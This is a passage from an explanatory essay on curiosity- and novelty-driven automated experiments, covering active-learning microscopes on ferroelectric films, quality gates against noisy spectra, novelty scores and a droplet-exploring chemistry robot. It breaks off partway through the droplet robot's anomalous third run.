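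A person or a program therefore has to choose the spots. According to *Experimental discovery of structure–property relationships in ferroelectric materials via active learning* (2022), operators used to choose them by trial and error, or by intuition from the topography and the visible domain walls. In that paper, a statistical model chose the spots instead, but it could target only a single number computed from each spectrum.

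Vatsavai, Narasimha and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity driven exploration to optimize structure–property learning in microscopy*, wanted to keep the whole spectrum. They used a neural network called Im2Spec, which compresses a square of the image 16 pixels wide into three numbers and expands these into a predicted spectrum of 256 values. The electric and elastic fields around a spot affect its response, so a square that is too small leaves out relevant surroundings. If the square is too large, the network is more likely to memorise its examples. A companion network, Spec2Im, reconstructs a piece of the image from a spectrum.

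The microscope's job was to find the spectra that would improve these networks fastest. This is a goal of a sort, but it names no property of the material. (The laboratory has tried other such goals on the same kind of instrument, including the novelty scores that Bulanadi, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Optimization*.)

### A second network for the first one's errors

Im2Spec's prediction error can be calculated only where the microscope has already measured a spectrum, so Vatsavai and colleagues trained a second network to predict the error elsewhere from the image alone. In each round, Im2Spec trains on the measured pairs of image and spectrum, and the program calculates its error on each pair. The second network learns to predict those errors, then estimates the error for every square in the image. The microscope measures the spot with the highest estimate, and the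 program adds the new pair to the data.

The error network reuses the compressing half of Im2Spec without changing its weights, so two places that Im2Spec reduces to the same three numbers get the same predicted error, even if they look different to a microscopist.

The score for a candidate spot $j$ is

$$A_j = 1 - e^{-\lambda\,|L_j-(1-\beta)|},$$

where $L_j$ is the predicted error scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The constant $\lambda$ was 0.1, and $\beta$ sets the preference. With $\beta = 1$ the score rises with the predicted error, which is the setting the researchers call curiosity-driven. With $\beta = 0$ it is highest where the network already predicts best.

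Each version started with 245 pairs, a fifth of the dataset, and chose 300 more points one at a time. This was a replay in which the spectra for the whole area had already been measured, and the program revealed each one only when it selected that point. The curious version chose points at the domain walls and at defects, where the relation between image and spectrum is complicated, and its error on test data fell steeply. The version with $\beta = 0$ stayed inside the domains.

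A second design, which the researchers tried on another lead titanate dataset, adds a bonus for variety:

$$A_j = (1-e^{-\lambda n})\,C_j + e^{-\lambda n}E_j, \qquad E_j = \Big(\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|\ell_i-\ell_j|}\Big)^{-1}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of spectra measured so far, $C_j$ is the predicted error and $\ell_j$ is the compressed version of the image around spot $j$. The sum runs over the measured spots, so the bonus $E_j$ is close to zero for a spot that resembles one of them. The bonus dominates at the beginning and fades as $n$ grows. Late in the experiment the microscope chooses spots almost entirely by predicted error, and little keeps it from measuring similar spots repeatedly.

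Im2Spec's errors shrink as it trains, so the error network is always learning out-of-date values. To deal with this, Vatsavai and colleagues divided each error by the current average. That keeps the numbers steady for most of the image, but the error in a noisy area stays the same while the average falls, so the divided error rises. If the average halves, the noisy area becomes twice as attractive relative to the fading bonus.

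The starting points also matter. If they leave out some kind of structure, the error network has no examples of Im2Spec failing on it and may predict a low error there, so the microscope may never measure it. Rewarding predicted error can therefore make the microscope miss structures it should explore, even if noise doesn't attract it. To address this, the researchers sorted the image squares into clusters of similar ones and began with a spot from each.

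### The gain and the warning

In the replay with the variety bonus, the program began with 30 spectra and chose 170 more, many of them on domain walls. By the end, the predicted error was lowest at the walls and highest inside the domains. The program favored the walls because the network predicted them badly, and stopped favoring them once the network had improved, which is how a curiosity reward should behave when there is something to learn.

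The resulting model had a lower overall error than one trained on randomly chosen points, and the difference was statistically significant. Vatsavai and colleagues show the size of the difference only in graphs, and they give the number of trials as 100 in the text but 30 in a caption. Random sampling was a fair baseline, since other standard schemes for spreading out the points did about as well.

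A variant that also rewarded the model's uncertainty did less well. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measured how much its predictions varied. Overall, this variant was no better than random sampling, but it did reduce the error on the ten worst-predicted points. This suggests that it concentrated its measurements on rare, difficult structures that hardly affect the average. A physicist interested in those structures might still prefer it.

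The team then let the algorithm control a real microscope, on a lead titanate film with a more complicated arrangement of domains. Im2Spec and Spec2Im led the instrument to different places. Vatsavai and colleagues trace this to the fact that several domain structures can produce the same loop, for example a structure and a rotated copy of it. Spec2Im can't determine from the loop which structure produced it, so part of its error will remain however many spectra the microscope takes, even with a perfect detector.

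After the Im2Spec run, the predicted error was concentrated in a few areas of the film, which the researchers thought might need more measurements. But the predicted error would also be high in an area of pure noise, or in one where the response depends on something below the surface that the image does not show.

Vatsavai and colleagues wrote that some points may keep a high error regardless of the amount of training data because the image there contains little or no information about the spectrum, "for example, if there is only noise in these areas". They suggested that a person could intervene, that the program could sometimes choose at random, or that it could avoid images similar to earlier ones whenever the error had stopped falling by more than some minimum. The last idea uses learning progress to decide when to move on, rather than as the reward. They did not test any of these remedies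 in the paper.

### Corrupting the data on purpose

Chowdhury, Narasimha and colleagues (2026) ran the test in *Quality-Controlled Active Learning via Gaussian Processes for Robust Structure-Property Learning*. Six of the seven authors had also worked on the earlier paper. The team took 1,225 pairs of image and spectrum from a lead titanate film and corrupted about 30 per cent of the spectra, concentrated in the upper right of the image, but left the images clean.

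Their curiosity score was a weighted sum of predicted error (90 per cent), distance from the points already measured (5 per cent) and similarity to the remaining candidates (5 per cent). This is close to a pure prediction-error reward, with only a small weight on variety.

The researchers compared four strategies over 25 rounds of sampling, with 30 trials of each. The first chose points at random, and the second followed the curiosity score. The third also followed the curiosity score, but its network had to learn an additional task, which the researchers hoped would make it less sensitive to noise. The fourth added a quality gate, which blocked places where the program expected poor spectra. The researchers calculated the final errors only on clean points, so a strategy could not lower its error by learning to imitate the corruption. The table gives the mean squared error after the last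 round, with its standard error.

| Strategy | Predicting the spectrum from the image | Predicting the image from the spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0355 ± 0.0005 | 0.0256 ± 0.0003 |
| Curious | 0.0394 ± 0.0009 | 0.0298 ± 0.0006 |
| Curious, with an additional task | 0.0365 ± 0.0006 | 0.0311 ± 0.0005 |
| Curious, with a quality gate | 0.0307 ± 0.0006 | 0.0208 ± 0.0004 |

The curious sampler's final error in predicting spectra from images was 11 per cent higher than the random sampler's, a gap nearly four times its standard error. The share of corrupted spectra in the curious sampler's training data kept rising, while the share in the random sampler's data stayed roughly constant. The curious sampler's error fell in the first rounds before it levelled off or rose, so anyone who had stopped the experiment early might have concluded that curiosity was working.

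The television in the maze only wasted the agent's time, but here the noise also damaged what the model learned, because Im2Spec was training to reproduce the corrupted spectra. In the reverse task, where the model predicts clean pieces of image from the corrupted spectra, Chowdhury and colleagues found that the noise affected the predictions noticeably less. Each useless input still took up a measurement that could have gone to a useful one, and the curious sampler lost to random sampling by 16 per cent, more than in the first task.

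In the reverse task, the network had to produce only 4 by 4 pixels from a spectrum, because reconstructing the full 16-by-16 square was too hard with any sampling strategy. The task was also less realistic, since the score compared the spectra of candidate points with those of points already chosen. This is possible only in a replay, because a live microscope does not have the spectrum of a place it has yet to measure. Vatsavai and colleagues had pointed out the same problem with their own bonus.

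The additional task helped a little when the network predicted spectra, because the task was to reproduce the clean image. In the reverse case, the additional task was to reproduce the corrupted spectra, and this strategy gathered the largest share of corrupted spectra of the four strategies. An additional prediction task therefore doesn't protect a network from noise if the task's target is also noise.

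### How the gate works

The gate rests on a piece of elementary mechanics. The cantilever in contact with the film behaves much like a weight on a spring, which vibrates most strongly at its resonance frequency. At each step of the steady voltage, the microscope drives the tip over a band of frequencies $\omega$ and records the strength and timing of the vibration. Chowdhury and colleagues fit this record with the response of a simple harmonic oscillator,

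$$H(x) = \frac{A e^{i\phi}}{x^2 - 1 - ix/Q}, \qquad x = \frac{\omega}{\omega_0},$$

where $A$ is the amplitude, $\phi$ the phase, $\omega_0$ the resonance frequency and $Q$ a number that describes how sharp the resonance is. The quality of the fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

with $y_i$ the measured values, $\hat y_i$ the fitted ones and $\bar y$ the average of the measured values. A perfect fit gives 1, and a fit no better than a constant gives 0. Averaging $R^2$ over all the voltages gives one quality score for the spot.

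This quality score is available only after a measurement, but the gate has to act before one. The program therefore fits a Gaussian process, which treats nearby places as similar, to the scores of the measured spots and uses it to predict a score for every other location. If a location's predicted score falls below a threshold, the program lowers its curiosity score so far that the microscope will not choose it. The program also drops measured spectra from the training data if their predicted quality is too low.

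The gated sampler collected a few corrupted spectra at the start, which was unavoidable because the quality map can locate the bad region only from measurements made there. After that, the sampler avoided the upper right of the image.

Oak Ridge researchers Liu, Vasudevan and Harris had earlier used a second model as a check. In *Active oversight and quality control in standard Bayesian optimization for autonomous experiments*, this model assessed the raw data during an experiment and restricted where the main model could sample. Their experiment optimised a chosen target, but such a check is needed more when the reward is prediction error, because bad data raise that reward.

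A specialist chose the threshold of 0.30 for the main test after looking at the spectra. Chowdhury and colleagues later repeated the test with five other thresholds.

| Threshold | Error in predicting the spectrum | Error in predicting the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0328 | 0.0249 |
| 0.22 | 0.0297 | 0.0196 |
| 0.42 | 0.0292 | 0.0214 |
| 0.62 | 0.0318 | 0.0259 |
| 0.82 | 0.0473 | 0.0506 |

Even the lowest threshold, which stops only spectra that the oscillator hardly fits, gave about three quarters of the main test's improvement in predicting spectra and a little over half of its improvement in predicting images. Most of the damage to Im2Spec evidently came from data so bad that almost any check would have caught them.

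At 0.82, however, the gate was worse than no gate. The error in predicting spectra was 20 per cent above that of the ungated curious sampler, and the error in predicting images was almost twice that of random sampling. This threshold left so few candidates that the program trained on a narrow set of very clean spectra. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that a specialist should stay involved in setting the threshold. That is sensible, although it means the experiment still depends on human judgement.

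### What the test leaves open

The researchers added the noise themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often real microscopes encounter such areas, but it does show that a microscope guided by an ordinary curiosity score on real spectra will seek one out if it exists. The arrangement also suited the gate, because the corruption lay mostly in one part of the image, and a Gaussian process over positions is good at finding such regions. Isolated bad points would be harder to predict from their neighbours. A worn tip would pose a different problem, because quality would then depend on when each measurement was made, and a map of positions would wrongly attribute the poor quality to the places the microscope happened to visit late.

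The comparison also omits random sampling with a gate, which would have been easy to add. The gated curious sampler beat plain random sampling, but it both avoided corrupted spectra and chose its points by predicted error, and the results don't separate the two effects. A random sampler that stayed out of the upper right of the image might have gained much of the same advantage. The earlier paper gives some reason to think that curiosity would still help on clean data, but it used different settings.

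The test also omitted the fixes designed for simulated agents, such as subtracting the predicted noise or rewarding learning progress. These need no theory of the cantilever, which would make them useful for instruments without a convenient formula. They can stop the program from returning to a noisy place but, unlike the gate, they leave the corrupted spectra it has already collected in the training data.

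### A strict threshold on a quiet film

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, also reported a live run on a film of bismuth ferrite, another ferroelectric. The microscope began with randomly chosen points, then took ten new spectra in each of ten steps. The threshold varied from step to step. In one step it was 0.9936, and the gate blocked part of the film. In the next it was 0.75 and nearly every location passed, so the microscope measured wherever the curiosity score was highest. Some of the early random spectra later fell below the threshold, and the program removed them from the training data.

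The run showed that the software could fit, map and gate while the instrument was working. It was weak evidence that the gate improves the outcome, because the film had little noise and there was no ungated run for comparison. The revised version, from June 2026, instead reports live runs on three regions of a lead titanate film. In those runs, the chosen points clustered near domain walls, where the researchers expected more complex responses.

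The quiet film raises the question of whether the gate partly favors strong signals. Chowdhury and colleagues compared the top tenth of the bismuth ferrite spectra, ranked by quality score, with the bottom tenth. The top spectra had larger loops and reacted more strongly to the voltage, which the researchers took as a sign that the gate selects measurements of higher physical fidelity. But the difference may partly reflect the formula for $R^2$, which compares the misfit with the total variation in the record. A strong vibration therefore scores higher than a weak one with the same noise.

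If the oscillator model describes the vibration perfectly and leaves only random noise, $R^2$ is about $S/(S+1)$, where $S$ is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. A threshold of 0.30 requires $S$ to be only about 0.43, and 0.75 requires 3, but 0.9936 requires about 155. A spot with $S = 400$ scores 0.9975 and passes the 0.9936 threshold. A spot that vibrates half as far, with equal noise, has $S = 100$, scores 0.990 and fails, even though nothing is wrong with the measurement. The film just responds less there, which may be useful to know about the material.

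A moderate threshold mainly removes bad data when the film is noisy, but a very strict one may mainly remove weak responses when the film is quiet. A model trained on the remaining data would then have too few examples of places where the film hardly reacts.

### When the error will not fall

A gate that requires agreement with a known model could also discard new physics. The risk depends on what the model describes. The oscillator formula describes the mechanical vibration, and the program fits it separately at each voltage, so the fit does not constrain the shape of the loop. A spot whose polarisation switched in a way never seen before would still pass, as long as the cantilever resonated cleanly at each step. This gate is therefore less likely to discard new physics than one that compared the loops themselves with a textbook example.

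The gate would reject a spot where the resonance itself was abnormal, for instance because the film's response was not proportional to the drive or because there were two peaks where the formula allows one. A faulty tip or an effect nobody had seen before might cause that. The average $R^2$ is low in both cases, as it is when the record is only noise. Repeating the measurement can help distinguish noise from a wrong formula, because the misfit changes each time if it comes from noise but stays nearly the same if the formula is wrong. But a program that avoids a spot just because one number fails a threshold never repeats the measurement there.

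Vatsavai and colleagues had proposed almost the opposite response to persistent error. If the error in a region stays high despite additional measurements, the microscope should switch to more advanced kinds of spectroscopy there. They also imagined replacing the neural network with a physical theory. The curiosity score would then direct the microscope to places where the theory fails, which could help improve the theory.

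The proposal suits errors caused by a missing variable, such as something beneath the surface that makes two places respond differently although they look identical in the image. A second kind of measurement may then reveal the cause, as with the badly calibrated instrument described earlier. In a region of detector noise, the second instrument would at least show that the film there is ordinary. Either result is more informative than taking another hundred points with the first instrument or never going back.

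The gate and the proposal could be combined if the quality score determined what the microscope did next at a location, rather than whether it left. A clean spectrum that the network keeps predicting badly is the best candidate for a second instrument. If the spectrum is poor, the microscope should first repeat the measurement and check the tip, then use the second instrument only if the same misfit returns. This would take considerable time, since the microscope has to measure a location several times to establish that the error there is not falling, and better spectroscopy is usually slower.

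Vatsavai and colleagues did not test their proposal. The corrupted dataset would not have been a fair test of it either, because the researchers added the noise to existing spectra, and a second instrument would have found nothing unusual in the film.

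## Novelty scores that mistake weak signals for discoveries

A novelty score measures only a result's distance from earlier results and needs no predictive model, so it can differ from a prediction-error reward. Im2Spec can perfectly predict a spectrum unlike any the microscope has recorded, or badly predict a near copy of an earlier one.

At Oak Ridge, Bulanadi and colleagues built INS2ANE (Integrated Novelty Score–Strategic Autonomous Non-Smooth Exploration), a system based on such scores. Their paper appeared online in October 2025. The program scores each loop by how much it differs from the others, and a model then learns to predict the score from the image around a spot.

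### Five ways to be unusual

The researchers first compared five scores on 10,000 loops from a lead titanate film. The polarisation points out of the surface in some of the film's domains, where the signal is strong, and lies in the plane of the film in others, where the signal is weaker relative to the noise.

| Score | What makes a loop novel | Structures with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
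| Distance to centroid | It is far from the average of all loops | Out-of-plane domains |
| Nearest neighbours | It is far from the loops most similar to it | One out-of-plane domain, and many domain walls |
| Isolation forest | A few random cuts through the data separate it from the rest | Domain walls, and one out-of-plane domain |
| One-class support vector machine | It lies near or beyond a boundary around the bulk of the loops | Much the same as distance to centroid |
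| Local outlier factor | Its surroundings are emptier than those of its neighbours | Domain walls only |

Bulanadi and colleagues rejected distance to centroid and the one-class support vector machine because both gave the in-plane domains middling novelty scores. They took this as a sign that the methods were scoring weak signals as unusual ones. They also rejected the local outlier factor, because it would have sent the microscope only to the domain walls. They kept the remaining two methods.

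Noise may be only part of the reason for the middling scores. If strong loops lie on one side of the average and weak loops on the other, a weak loop would be some distance from the average even if it were measured perfectly, and loops of intermediate strength would be closest to it. That could explain why the domain walls, the rarest structures in the dataset, got the lowest novelty scores when novelty was measured by distance to centroid.

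The choice also depended on knowledge that researchers would not have about a new sample. They had a complete map of the film and knew which domains gave weak signals. They also calculated the scores from all 10,000 loops. A live experiment starts with about ten, and a score can rank the same loop differently when there are so few others to compare it with.

### Why noise looks new

An invented example shows how noise can outrank a discovery. Suppose that each spectrum has 64 channels, with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each. If $\delta$ is the real distance between two spectra, the squared distance $d^2$ between their measured versions averages

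$$\mathbb{E}[d^2] = \delta^2 + 2 \times 64 \times \sigma^2 .$$

The noise term is always positive because squaring makes errors in either direction add to the distance. *Representational models* (2017), a paper on comparing patterns of brain activity, describes the same upward bias.

Two spectra with noise of 0.2 and no real difference between them have an average squared distance of 5.12, so they lie about 2.26 apart. If the noise is only 0.02 but one spectrum has a real feature of height 0.5 across 8 channels, the feature adds 2 to the squared distance and the noise adds 0.05, so the spectra lie about 1.43 apart. A score based on distance would therefore rate the pair that differs only by noise as more novel than the pair with the real feature.

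Both noise levels could come from the same detector. If a region gives a tenth of the usual signal and the program scales every spectrum to the same height, its noise rises from 0.02 to 0.2. Without the scaling, equal detector noise adds the same amount to every squared distance, so it doesn't favour weak regions.

The noisy region also keeps scoring as novel after repeated visits, because no two samples of noise are alike, as with the television's pictures. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest earlier spectrum. After one visit to the real feature, a second spectrum from the same place is only about 0.23 from the first, so the score no longer favors returning there. In the noisy region, even after a hundred visits, the nearest earlier spectrum would typically still be about 1.8 away.

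*BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2024) reduces the problem by smoothing the recorded measurements. (Pratiush and colleagues adapted this method for their electron microscope.) A Gaussian process estimates the underlying result at each measured point, and the program calculates novelty from these estimates instead of the raw readings. On a simulated problem tested at four noise levels, smoothing led to a wider range of results at every level, and its advantage grew with the noise. But the method assumes equal noise everywhere, so it may smooth too little in a region that is much noisier than the rest and leave some of the false novelty in place.

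### Returning to one region

Even a score that handled noise perfectly could keep the microscope in one place. An ordinary acquisition rule looks for a maximum, and Bulanadi and colleagues warn that it may keep searching the same "novel" region. Pratiush and colleagues point out that when measurements cluster in one area, the experimenter cannot cleanly tell during the run whether the interesting behaviour is really concentrated there or the rule has become trapped.

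To keep the search moving, INS2ANE uses a sampling rule from Biswas, Vasudevan and colleagues (2024), in *SANE*. The program keeps a list of places on which it has focused. For each candidate $x$ it takes the ordinary acquisition score $u(x)$, the distance $f_1$ to the current focus and the average distance $f_3$ to the earlier ones. It then uses one of two scores:

$$\frac{u(x)}{f_1+f_3} \qquad \text{or} \qquad u(x)\,(f_1+f_3).$$

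Dividing by the distances keeps the microscope near places it has already found, and multiplying by them sends it away from those places. The user decides in advance when the program does each. In one test, it divided for the first 60 steps and multiplied for the last 40.

Every five steps, the program also checks whether to move its focus. If a recent result is better than the current focus, the program moves there. Otherwise it looks for a result that is nearly as good but far from all previous focuses, and uses a partly random rule to decide whether to move to it.

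This rule spreads the measurements out, but it doesn't check whether a result is real. If the target is novelty, a second noisy patch can look like an excellent place to measure next. Biswas and colleagues warn that without a safeguard, their method can settle on a "fake" region with high probability. They added a gate based on human judgement. A specialist marked the first few loops as good or bad, and a model used these marks to estimate which other places would give usable data.

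They tested the gate on bismuth ferrite containing varying amounts of samarium. At high samarium content the material is no longer ferroelectric and its loops are nearly closed, so the switching voltages the program extracts are mostly noise, and some were falsely low. A standard optimiser looking for low voltages spent much of its time on these false values, while the gated version avoided them. On lead titanate, however, the strictest gate kept the program out of a region with large, well-formed loops because the region was close to the estimated boundary of bad data. With a looser gate, the program found the region.

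Bulanadi and colleagues describe only the sampling rule as part of INS2ANE, and no gate. Their protection against noise was the choice of score.

### What the novelty runs found

The researchers replayed five experiments on the lead titanate dataset, each with ten initial loops and about 200 further measurements. One experiment targeted loops with a large area, a standard physical descriptor. The other four targeted novelty, some with the strategic sampling rule and some without. The researchers measured how well each model predicted loop area across the film. They also calculated the variability of the collected loops by taking the standard deviation among the loops at each measurement step and averaging it over all steps.

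| What guided the microscope | Lowest error in predicting loop area | Final variability |
|---|---|---|
| Loop area | 0.18 | about 0.14 |
| Isolation-forest novelty | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Nearest-neighbour novelty | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Isolation-forest novelty with strategic sampling | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Nearest-neighbour novelty with strategic sampling | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Random choice | – | 0.140 |

All the runs started with an error of 0.24. The error in the search for large loops reached its minimum after 80 measurements, then rose to 0.30 as the search collected more loops of the same kind. So the runs that didn't target loop area ended up predicting it better than the run that did. This is the study's best evidence that novelty scores brought in useful information, since noise would not have helped a model predict loop area. The evidence would be stronger with a random baseline for the prediction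 error, because random choice beat a curious sampler in the corrupted-data test described earlier.

Strategic sampling did not raise the final variability. It also made predictions worse during the first 40 measurements, with errors of up to 0.29 for isolation forest and 0.39 for nearest neighbours. A laboratory limited to 40 measurements might have done better without it.

The live runs on a ferroelectric film began with ten random points and continued until the microscope had measured 100 loops. Variability fell gradually when the search targeted large loops. When novelty scores guided the search, variability jumped at the start and then declined slowly, and with strategic sampling it jumped again at around step 30. Bulanadi and colleagues think this second jump occurred because the microscope had discovered another novel region.

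### Diversity or noise

The novelty runs clearly scored higher on variability than random choice, whose score differed by only about 0.003 from one set of 200 points to another. But variability alone cannot distinguish diverse behaviour from noisy measurement. If the real loops have a standard deviation $s$ at some step and the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$, the measured standard deviation is $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. Extra noise of about 0.1 would raise variability from 0.14 to 0.17 without any new kind of loop. A worn tip that began to give erratic readings at step 30 could also have produced a jump like the one in the live run.

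The novelty-driven runs spent more time than the area-driven run in the large in-plane domains, where the signal was weak. But the area-driven run hardly visited those domains, so almost any broader search would have gone there more often, and the difference doesn't prove that noise attracted the novelty-driven runs.

Variability is an odd measure of diversity even when there is no noise. Suppose a microscope has measured two kinds of spot on a film, with responses of 0 and 1. If a tenth of the measurements come from one kind, the standard deviation is 0.3. It rises to 0.5 when both kinds are measured equally often, although nothing new has been found. If a third kind with a response of 0.5 is then discovered and all three are measured equally often, the standard deviation falls to 0.41, so the score drops after a real discovery.

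Tang and colleagues instead divide the possible results into ranges and measure the share of ranges that the search has reached. The third kind of spot would count as progress by this measure. But they calculate the share from the true results, which are known only in a simulation. In a laboratory, noise can push a reading into a range that the material never reaches.

### Measuring the same spot twice

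The obvious check on a surprising loop is to measure it again. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, discuss distance estimates for brain data that use repeated measurements to remove the bias from noise. If $a$ and $a'$ are two measurements of one spot, and $b$ and $b'$ two measurements of another, an estimate of this kind is

$$\sum_{c=1}^{64}(a_c-b_c)(a'_c-b'_c).$$

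Independent errors are as likely to make each product negative as positive, so they cancel on average. In the invented example, the noisy pair would now score 0 on average, give or take 0.64, and the real feature would score 2.00, give or take 0.06, so the real feature would now correctly rank higher.

On a ferroelectric film, though, the first measurement can change what the second one finds. Each measurement applies up to 20 volts over three cycles. According to Bulanadi and colleagues, this may switch the polarisation, inject charge into the film, and cause electrochemical reactions that strain it, sometimes irreversibly. If a strange loop is followed by an ordinary one, the first may have been noise, or the measurement may have destroyed whatever was unusual about the spot. Even if the second loop is also strange, the first measurement may have caused the strangeness.

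If two spots were identical before the first measurement, the product formula still averages zero when one of them is later damaged, as long as the errors remain independent. But damage can shrink or exaggerate a real difference, and the formula can't correct for changes that happen while the microscope records the first loop. Using a nearby spot that looks the same in the image avoids the damage, but that spot may differ below the surface.

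For the same reason, the researchers could not rerun the live experiment on identical film. They ran each procedure in four places, once with isolation forest and three times with nearest neighbours. Differences between the procedures' results therefore also reflect differences between the places, and the two are hard to separate with only four runs of each procedure.

### Scoring change instead of difference

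At Brookhaven National Laboratory, Carbone, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible formulation of value for experiment interpretation and design*, took another approach. They asked staff and users of an X-ray facility which measurements they found valuable, and wrote a formula that favours places where a small change in conditions produces a large change in the result:

$$U_i = \sum_j g(y_i,y_j)\,\exp\!\left[-\frac{h(x_i,x_j)^2}{2\,h_{\min}(x_i)^2}\right].$$

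Here $g$ is the distance between two results, $h$ is the distance between the conditions that produced them, and $h_{\min}$ is the distance to the nearest other condition. Results from distant conditions have little weight, so a result gets a high value only if it differs from the results from nearby conditions.

This helps with weak but steady signals. In 375 nanoparticle syntheses, one group of conditions gave particles that absorbed no light. An anomaly detector could flag them as unusual, but their value was close to zero because neighbouring conditions gave the same blank spectrum.

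Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that at a low signal-to-noise ratio the formula overvalues changes in the noise, especially if some regions are noisier than others. The nearest neighbour always has a weight of about 0.61, however close it is, so in the invented example it would contribute about 1.37 in the noisy region and 0.87 at the real feature. Taking measurements closer together would shrink the differences across a gradual change, but the contribution in the noisy region would stay at 1.37.

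They recommend replacing the raw distance with one that does not respond to noise. For X-ray measurements of barium titanate, they compared the outputs of neural networks trained on simulated patterns of its four known phases. With this distance, the program concentrated on the subtle transitions between the phases, whereas with raw distances it did no better than conventional sampling. A drawback is that networks trained to recognise four phases may treat a fifth as a poor example of one of them.

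## A droplet robot and the room temperature nobody had recorded

An automated experiment can explore without scoring its results for surprise or novelty. In *A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior* (2020), Grizou, Points and colleagues at the University of Glasgow describe a robot they built to choose a target result before each experiment and then search for a recipe that might produce it. They call this the first use of a curiosity algorithm to explore a physical system on a fully automated laboratory platform. The robot's best-known discovery began with a run that went wrong, probably because of the room temperature.

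### Choosing the result first

The robot mixes four oils (octanoic acid, diethyl phthalate, 1-octanol and 1-pentanol) and places four droplets of the mixture in a dish of soapy, strongly alkaline water. As the oils dissolve, the surface tension around a droplet can become uneven, which makes the droplet move. Droplets may also split or merge. A camera records the dish for 90 seconds, and software calculates the droplets' average speed and average number from the video. These two numbers define the behaviour space, the set of possible outcomes the researchers used to measure variety.

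Grizou, Points and Cronin explain in *Developmental robotics in a chemistry lab* that most recipes produce droplets that don't move, so a random search uses most of its experiments on them. They compare the problem to finding out where a robot arm can reach when one can directly set only its joint positions. Robotics researchers had dealt with that by choosing where the hand should go and then working out the joint positions. *Recode*, a programming notebook on the method, credits the idea to Oudeyer and Kaplan in 2007.

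Grizou and colleagues used the simplest version, random goal exploration. The program first draws a target at random, say a speed of 12 millimetres per second and 7 droplets. It then fits a model to all the results so far, which predicts the speed and droplet count for any recipe, and searches for the recipe whose prediction lies closest to the target:

$$p = \arg\min_{p'} \lVert g - \hat f(p')\rVert .$$

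Here $g$ is the target, $p'$ is a candidate recipe, and $\hat f(p')$ is the model's prediction for it. The robot makes the chosen recipe, and the program adds the actual result to the data, however far it is from the target. The next experiment gets a new target.

An earlier version of the paper, *Exploration of Self-Propelling Droplets Using a Curiosity Driven Robotic Assistant* (2019), gives the settings. The first 20 recipes are random. After that, the model predicts each recipe's result from the 20 most similar recipes in the data. Targets range from 0 to 20 for both speed and droplet count. The upper limit is more than twice the highest value seen before for either measure, so more than three quarters of the targets lie outside the observed range. These targets are still useful because the closest recipe the program can find is usually at the edge of what the droplets have done so far.

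### Erratic recipes and lucky runs

This procedure does not reward unpredictability. Suppose one recipe always gives a speed of 4 mm/s, while another gives speeds from 0 to 8 mm/s that average 4. A prediction-error reward would keep sending the robot back to the erratic recipe. In goal exploration, a well-trained model predicts 4 mm/s for both recipes, so no target would lead the robot to choose the erratic one over the steady one.

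The protection depends on what the researchers put in the behaviour space. If they had included the first droplet's initial direction, and that direction was random, the program would have kept drawing targets that no recipe could reliably hit. The random directions would also have spread the results across the space, which would have looked like successful exploration. In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017), Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer ran a more elaborate form of goal exploration on a humanoid robot among distractors, with separate sets of goals for separate objects. The droplet program, however, drew its targets evenly from a single space.

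A lucky run can still affect the droplet robot in two ways. It can mislead the model, though usually not for long. If nineteen similar recipes gave 2 mm/s and one freak run gave 12, a plain average of the twenty would be 2.5. The actual model gives more weight to the most similar recipes, so its prediction close to the freak run would be higher. The next time the program drew a fast target, it might choose a recipe from that neighbourhood, and the new, slow results would pull the prediction back down. (The visit could last a little longer than necessary, because the robot prepares several experiments at once and the model lacks the seven latest results.)

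The other effect is a permanent one on the measure of success. Grizou and colleagues plotted each experiment as a point in the behaviour space and calculated the area of a shape drawn around the points. The robot did not have to repeat a recipe before its result counted, so a single lucky run could count as explored territory. To limit the effect of outliers, the researchers used an alpha shape instead of the simplest outline, the convex hull, which one outlier can enlarge greatly. An alpha shape joins neighbouring points into triangles and leaves out triangles that are too large. A freak result far from all the others therefore adds no area, but a mildly lucky run just beyond the edge does, as do several freak results close together.

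The most extreme results also tend to be partly luck. If droplet speed varied between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm/s, the fastest of 1,000 runs would typically be about 1.6 mm/s above the recipe's average. Grizou and colleagues write that curiosity algorithms are designed to maximise the number of "new and reproducible observations", but random goal exploration has no step that checks reproducibility.

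### Goal exploration against random recipes

In the main comparison, each method had three runs of 1,000 experiments at each of two temperatures. The table gives averages and standard deviations. An experiment counts as active if the droplets' average speed exceeded 3 mm/s.

| | Goal exploration | Random recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of behaviour space covered at 27.0°C (%) | 73.4 ± 15.2 | 22.5 ± 2.1 |
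| Active experiments at 27.0°C | 395.0 ± 16.5 | 28.7 ± 0.9 |
| Active experiments at 22.6°C | 93 ± 43.1 | 19.3 ± 7.6 |

Lucky runs can't explain the difference in active experiments at 27°C, because luck might push a few slow recipes past 3 mm/s but not more than 350 of them. The coverage figures are less secure. Nobody knows the full range of what the droplets can do, so the figures are shares of the area that all six runs at 27°C reached together, and a lucky run in any of the six changes that total. Still, goal exploration needed only 128 experiments to cover as much as random search did in 1,000. The phrase "an order of magnitude more variety" in the paper's abstract fits the 14-fold difference in active experiments better than the 3.3-fold difference in area.

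Goal exploration achieved this with a narrower range of recipes, trying many mixtures rich in diethyl phthalate and low in octanoic acid and hardly any of the reverse. That is efficient if only speed and droplet count matter, but the robot would have missed a mixture that did something remarkable without moving or dividing. Grizou and colleagues acknowledged that their choice of behaviour space may have limited what the robot could discover, and planned to have software construct the space from the videos.

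### The slow third run

The anomaly came earlier, in the summer of 2016, when the team was first testing the algorithm. They used a slightly different setup, with a red dye and a behaviour space of speed and change of shape. In each of the first two runs, the robot found droplets that moved faster than 5 mm/s. In the third run, with the same oils and algorithm, it found none in 1,000 experiments.

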